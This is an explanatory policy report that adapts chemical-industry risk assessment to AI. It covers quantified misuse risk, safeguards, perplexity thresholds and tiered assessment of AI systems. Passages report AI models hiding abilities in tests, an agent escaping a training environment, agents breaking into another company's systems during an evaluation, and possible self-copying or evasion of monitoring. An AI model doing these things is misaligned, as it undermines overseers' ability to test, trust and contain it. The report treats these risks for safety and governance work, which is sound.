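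GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026) considered software that spreads between computers by itself and destroys data. The main obstacle for attackers is finding flaws that let a worm take over widely used software without anyone clicking anything. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to exploit such flaws, the extra damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. In a small survey, experts and forecasters roughly tripled their estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 when they assumed this ability was widely available.

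The worm study could draw on real attacks, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, but a catastrophic attack on the US power grid has no comparable precedent. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes such an attack as a week-long blackout affecting about 100 million people, which would be roughly 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

### Adding safeguards to the calculation

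Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, whereas *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could estimate the safeguards' effect. Testers measure how long it takes to get dangerous help from the protected model. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up before spending that much time, and compares the remaining risk with the risk if it had never released the model.

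Here is an example with invented figures, assuming that each successful attack kills 10,000 people:

| Situation | Successful attacks per 1,000 years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not release the model | 10 | 100 |
| It releases the model without safeguards | 50 | 500 |
| It releases the model with safeguards | 15 | 150 |

With safeguards, the model adds 50 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards prevent another 350. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra included a refusal rate but not this kind of calculation.

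The weakest part of the calculation is estimating how many attackers are deterred by the time it takes to break the safeguards. Testers might find that this takes 50 hours, but they can only guess how many attackers would give up before then. If someone published a working method, everyone else could break the safeguards in minutes.

### Arguments for and against rough numbers

SaferAI draws on the history of nuclear power to argue for quantifying AI risk. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. The study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. Critics attacked the study, and the commission later rejected some of its findings, but the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with seemingly minor events of this kind.

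Publishing the calculation also lets other people find mistakes, such as inconsistent figures, that they could not find in a rating of "low". In the ransomware model, two of the three estimates of yearly attempts are based on a 10% success rate, but the model's nine steps give 6.4%. Using 6.4% throughout would raise those two estimates from 350 and 400 to about 550 and 625.

One commenter on SaferAI's post argued that asking experts directly for the total damage would be more accurate than using a formula to combine their estimates for each step. Experts could then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as more criminals taking up a profitable attack or governments intervening. If experts agree on each step but not on the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and the formula hides that disagreement.

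SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may be imagining different attacks. It said it did not know whether the better answers to narrow questions made up for the errors from combining them, and it hopes to try both methods. That would be worthwhile because the two methods have different weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5% may reflect everything the experts know, but readers cannot tell from the figure how the experts reached it.

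A risk figure can also end discussion too early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores". Consultants' "acceptable" risk figures had that effect offshore. A single figure quoted by an AI developer could do the same, and few readers would realise that it depended on a guess about how many criminals rent ransomware.

The way an event is defined can change how large its risk appears. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance of harm from one conversation with an AI system may be tiny, while the chance of harm from at least one conversation in a year is much higher. For example, if one conversation in a billion causes serious harm and people have a billion conversations a year, the chance of at least one such case is 63%.

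The same paper notes that a cautious regulator could use the top of an uncertain range, while one that wanted to avoid unnecessary rules could use the bottom. For the ransomware attack, this choice changes the estimate by a factor of 200, whereas AI changes it by a factor of about two and a half on the simulated experts' figures. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which facts and assumptions matter than for deciding whether the total risk is below a fixed limit.

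## Setting the depth of assessment for AI systems of differing capability

A step-by-step calculation like the one for ransomware takes a lot of experts' time, and few people would want one for every program that sorts letters. HSE deals with the same problem at chemical sites by matching the depth of assessment to the size of the hazard, the people nearby and the risk that remains with existing safeguards in place.

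HSE has not proposed using its factors for AI, and AI laws and company frameworks have their own ways of sorting models. Applying HSE's factors to AI is therefore an inference. Some apply well to AI, but others would need changing.

### Training compute in place of tonnes

COMAH starts from the quantity of dangerous substances, which is easy to check and has a known relation to harm. Doubling the LPG in a vessel, for example, makes the fireball's radius about a quarter larger. The nearest equivalent in AI is training compute, which the EU and California already use to sort models. Its relation to harm is much looser and changes from year to year.

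In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. California's SB 53 applies only above that threshold. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that the threshold could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ since June.

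A lower threshold would cover more models now, but the same problem would return as algorithms improved. Tonnage thresholds for chlorine don't have this problem because its toxicity doesn't change over time.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed measuring what an AI system's training achieved instead of how much computing it took. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that developers kept to it.

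Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Lower is better. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely words. If the probability is always one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually quote the logarithm, which they call pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, when the developer trains the model on tasks by rewarding good results.

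Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He also published the company's own figures, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, Pachocki wrote that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8.

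Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The main one is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table below sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests:

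| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although almost three years separated them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concluded loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. Screening like HSE's needs an indication of the most a model can do, because it depends on an estimate that is unlikely to be too low.

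Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a developer could make the figure look worse at almost no cost.

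Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to train smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, reports that Anthropic's scores for misaligned behaviour in four recent models improve steadily from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, because the largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which could have made it behave better.

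Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be worth having. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds that among models anyone can download, those with equally good pretraining still gained capability about half as fast as the best ones. If that also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

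Companies' scores are not directly comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own data. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore does not mean that it predicts text three times better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

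OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to slow AI down, not how thoroughly to assess each model. Loss would be a safer guide to the depth of assessment if it could only increase that depth. A new model with a much lower loss than its predecessor could go straight to a full assessment. A model with the same loss would still need capability tests, because o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o.

The figures also affect how often to repeat an assessment. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. COMAH's five-yearly review would be far too slow for a developer whose models change that quickly.

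### Users, tools and access

The LPG depot would need a deeper assessment if 1,500 people lived beside it instead of 150. For an AI system, the equivalents of location and population are who uses it, what it can access and what it may do without approval. The same model is a small hazard when it summarises meeting notes and a much larger one when it can log in to a hospital's network. Neither compute nor perplexity reflects this difference. O'Shei (2026) writes in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a credential for using another company's service).

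HSE's attention to the type of population also applies well to AI systems. A chatbot that counsels distressed teenagers needs more scrutiny than the same chatbot answering accountants' tax questions.

For AI systems, permissions are a better boundary than distance, because an attack over the internet does not weaken with distance. An agent that can open only one folder can damage only what is in that folder, provided it cannot get around that restriction.

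Access can also change much faster than a neighbourhood. A housing estate takes years to build, whereas a customer could connect a chatbot to a payment system in an afternoon without telling the developer. The developer would therefore have to assess what the model can do, and the company using it would have to assess what it can reach.

HSE also counts the people on site. The equivalent for AI is a model's use inside the company that built it, which can begin long before release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents. An assessor could use both measurements to decide whether an unreleased model already needs a full assessment.

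### The worst credible harm

A worst-case death toll is too narrow a measure for AI, because a system could also empty people's bank accounts or shut down public services. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is a reasonable starting point because it covers deaths, serious injuries and financial damage.

An assessor could find the worst credible harm by borrowing CDOIF's screening method for pollution, which looks for a source, a pathway and a receptor. In an AI system, the source would be a dangerous ability, the pathway would be a means of using it, and the receptor would be whoever is harmed. A program that can only output one of five labels has no pathway to the power grid, however capable its model is. If the same model can send email, a pathway may exist, and the developer could then drop the scenario only by showing that some other link is missing.

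This is stricter than asking whether a disaster is believable. Under that test, a developer could dismiss the worst cases as "non credible", as chemical companies once did.

### Safeguards and precedent

HSE bases the depth of assessment partly on the risk that remains with existing safeguards in place, but it works out the worst case as if those safeguards had failed. AI companies already treat dangerous abilities in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and use biological weapons.

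Safeguards are harder to credit in an AI system than in a process plant, because people actively look for ways around a model's refusals, whereas the chance of a valve sticking does not depend on what anyone wants. A model that refuses 83% of dangerous requests today may refuse far fewer after someone publishes a way around its refusals. The assessor should therefore give most credit to safeguards that do not depend on the model's behaviour, such as a spending limit that the bank enforces. As under COMAH, a safeguard that the developer only plans to add should not count.

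The offshore industry's decision framework includes novelty, which is not among HSE's five factors. Almost every leading AI model is new in some respect, so the assessor would need to ask what is new about each one rather than just label it "novel". Last year's model becomes a new kind of hazard if it is given control of a bank account, while a new chatbot may be new only in name if its abilities, access and users are the same as last year's.

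### Three imaginary systems

The three systems below are invented, and no law or company framework prescribes the depths that follow. They show how the factors might work together:

| Factor | Document classifier | Open-weight chatbot | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Sorts an insurer's letters into five categories | Writes text and simple software, but is well behind the best models | Among the best at writing software and finding security flaws |
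| Users and access | The insurer's staff, with no other tools | Anyone, with whatever tools they connect | Businesses, with internet access, computers and a bank account |
| Worst credible harm | Delays for people who urgently need money | Widespread fraud, or some help for a violent attacker | An attack on essential services that kills many people |
| Safeguards that count | Staff read every letter | Very few, because users can remove them | Monitoring, human approval and spending limits |
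| Precedent | Many similar systems | Earlier open-weight models | Very little |

### The document classifier

A qualitative assessment would be enough for the classifier. The insurer's software accepts one of five labels and discards anything else, so the model cannot send a message or run a program. The insurer would describe the possible mistakes, compare the system with good practice for handling customers' data, and test it on letters that staff had already sorted.

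The insurer would still need to calculate the consequences of errors, as the depot's operator did for the fireball. If the classifier handles 200,000 letters a year and mislabels 1% of them, 2,000 go to the wrong team. If one in 100 of those is urgent, 20 people a year face a delay. The insurer would have to show that staff notice misdirected letters and pass them on quickly.

The classifier would move up a level if the insurer let it reject claims no person had read, or if an ambulance service used it to sort emergency calls. In both cases the consequences would be more serious, although the model had not changed.

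### The open-weight chatbot

The chatbot would need a semi-quantitative assessment. Its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Some users will train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Before releasing the weights, the developer should do the same, test the altered version, and place each kind of misuse in a band of likelihood and severity.

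Suppose a million people download the chatbot and one in 10,000 uses it for fraud. If it helps each of these 100 fraudsters cheat ten more people a year, it adds 1,000 victims a year. But if 90 of the fraudsters would otherwise have used an equally good free model, releasing this one adds only about 100. These guesses are too rough for a precise figure but good enough to choose a band.

The evidence would include test results for the altered version, the reasons for each band, and a comparison with a fully assessed open-weight model. Comparing the chatbot only with the latest release could hide a gradual increase. If ten releases each score 2% higher than the one before, the last scores 22% above the starting point, although no single step looks important.

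The chatbot would move up a level if the altered version was better at something dangerous than every model people could already download. The developer could then no longer argue that a determined attacker had an equally good alternative.

### The frontier agent

The agent would need the deepest assessment, but no single method would suit all its hazards. The developer could calculate the risk of unauthorised payments, much as the depot's operator used LOPA for a split hose:

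| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tasks the agent carries out | 1,000,000 a year |
| It attempts a payment nobody authorised | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| Monitoring software misses the payment | 0.1 |
| The person who approves payments misses it too | 0.2 |
| **Unauthorised payments** | **0.2 a year** |

With a limit of $50,000 on each payment, the expected loss is at most $10,000 a year. If whatever deceives the software always deceives the person too, there would be one unauthorised payment a year and the expected loss could reach $50,000. The developer could test for this by staging false invoices and checking whether the software and the person notice them.

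The developer could not do a similar calculation for an agent that breaks into a hospital's network or copies itself to computers outside the developer's control. For these hazards, the developer would write a safety case explaining how the harm could happen and what would prevent it. The evidence should include attempts by outside experts to defeat each barrier, with the agent's help. Someone other than the developer should judge whether the case is good enough.

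The agent is already at the top level of assessment. If its abilities or access grew, or if one of its barriers turned out to be weak, more analysis would not be enough. Until it had a better safety case, the developer would have to restrict the agent, for example by removing its internet access.

### When nothing limits the worst case

A 60-tonne vessel cannot release more than 60 tonnes of LPG, so the depot's analyst can calculate the largest possible fireball. Nothing comparable limits the harm from a highly capable agent, so any estimate of its worst credible harm depends partly on what the assessor can imagine.

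This is a serious problem for calculating a risk but a smaller one for choosing how deep the assessment should be. If the deepest assessment applied to any system that could plausibly kill 50 people, the assessor would not need to know whether it could kill a thousand or a million. Knowing the limit on a chemical site's inventory was also less reassuring than it seemed. Buncefield's operator knew how much petrol its tanks held, but few people in the industry expected such a violent explosion.

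### Choosing a tier before testing

The depot's operator can estimate its worst case from the size of a tank. An AI developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and only then learns how much testing the model needed. Testing can also cause harm. According to METR, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The developer therefore has to choose how tightly to contain a model before knowing how capable it is.

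One solution would be to put every system in the highest tier until its developer shows that it belongs in a lower one. Mistakes would then usually lead to too much assessment rather than too little. The amount of work would be absurd for the insurer's classifier unless its developer could get it moved down quickly, for example with a one-page demonstration that it has no pathway to serious harm. The chatbot's developer could get it moved down by showing that the altered model is weaker than a fully assessed one on every relevant test.

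The developer of the most capable model could not use either way out of the highest tier, since no stronger model would exist for comparison. That seems reasonable, because only a few companies build such models and they can afford the work. But poor testing can make a model look weaker than it is, so the rule would need a minimum standard for the tests. Otherwise, the least careful developers would find it easiest to avoid the highest tier.

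### Models that behave differently in tests

A model may also behave differently if its instructions suggest it is being tested. If it hid its abilities, as GPT-6 Astra did on OpenAI's instructions, a low score might put a dangerous model in a low tier.

The assessor can deal with part of this problem by assuming that all safeguards fail, including the model's own good behaviour. The assessor would then estimate how much damage the model could do with its abilities and access if it tried. Restraint during a test would not lower this estimate. But this does not help with an ability that the model has hidden successfully, because the assessor would not know to include it.

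Pretraining loss might help developers detect when a model deliberately underperforms on capability tests, although this is speculative. Loss gives a rough lower bound on capability, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning. If a new model predicts text much better than its predecessor and goes through similar training afterwards, but scores worse at hacking, the developer would have a reason to distrust the score. The later training has to be similar because differences in it could also explain a lower score. GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable.

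If we assume that safeguards fail, every highly capable model would end up in the top tier, however well its developer protected it, and developers would have less reason to improve their safeguards. HSE's approach suggests a compromise in which safeguards would not change the worst case that sets the tier, but the developer would consider good evidence for them when deciding whether to release the model.

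### Weights that nobody can recall

The authorities can stop a chemical works from operating. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw an AI model, but if the company has published the weights, people will keep their copies. Safety therefore depends more on the assessment before publication. In this respect, the offshore system, which requires a safety case to be accepted before start-up, is a closer parallel than COMAH.

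An open-weight model can also become more dangerous after release. Ivanov's results suggest that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from equally good pretraining. If so, people may be able to apply next year's methods to weights that a developer publishes today. The developer could allow for this by starting the deeper assessment at a lower test score than for a model that stays on its own computers.

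The developer could also offer the chatbot through a website for six months before publishing the weights. Watching how people misused it would provide some evidence, but not about what they would do after removing the safeguards. One advantage of open weights for assessment is that outsiders can repeat the developer's tests and look for dangers it missed.

### Numbers where they are weakest

HSE generally expects more calculation as the risk rises. Applied to AI, the same rule would require the most calculation for the newest systems, which have the least data to support it.

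Testing can provide some of the numbers. If an agent completes *n* independent test tasks without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The developer would therefore need about 3 million faultless tasks to show that the agent fails less than once in a million tasks. At that rate, an agent that carries out a million tasks a year could still fail about once a year. To show that a disaster would happen less than once in 1,000 years, the developer would need about 3 billion faultless tasks, and the agent would have to behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

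The deepest assessment should therefore not always be the most numerical. The offshore framework allows for this by including precaution for decisions that are both dangerous and very uncertain. For the frontier agent, that would mean calculating the risk from payments, writing a safety case for the disasters, and restricting the agent wherever the case was weak.

Two AI companies have recently taken precautions of this kind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the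 delay. Anthropic's delay therefore fits HSE's precautionary principle better than OpenAI's pause does, because the principle does not require an accident to happen first.

A precaution also needs conditions for ending it. The operator of the platform with the corroded caisson stopped production, then worked out which inspections and repairs would make it safe to restart. A six-week delay gives a company time to improve its security but does not show that its security has improved. Altman and Brockman's proposal would tie each step to evidence of safeguards, although they have not said what evidence would be enough.

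Larsen and colleagues also warn that if research on better training methods continues while a limit is in force, a company that later passes the limit could make a sudden jump in capability, so they would restrict some of that research too. Without such a restriction, the first model after a pause could differ from its predecessor much more than usual, and its developer could rely less on comparing the two.
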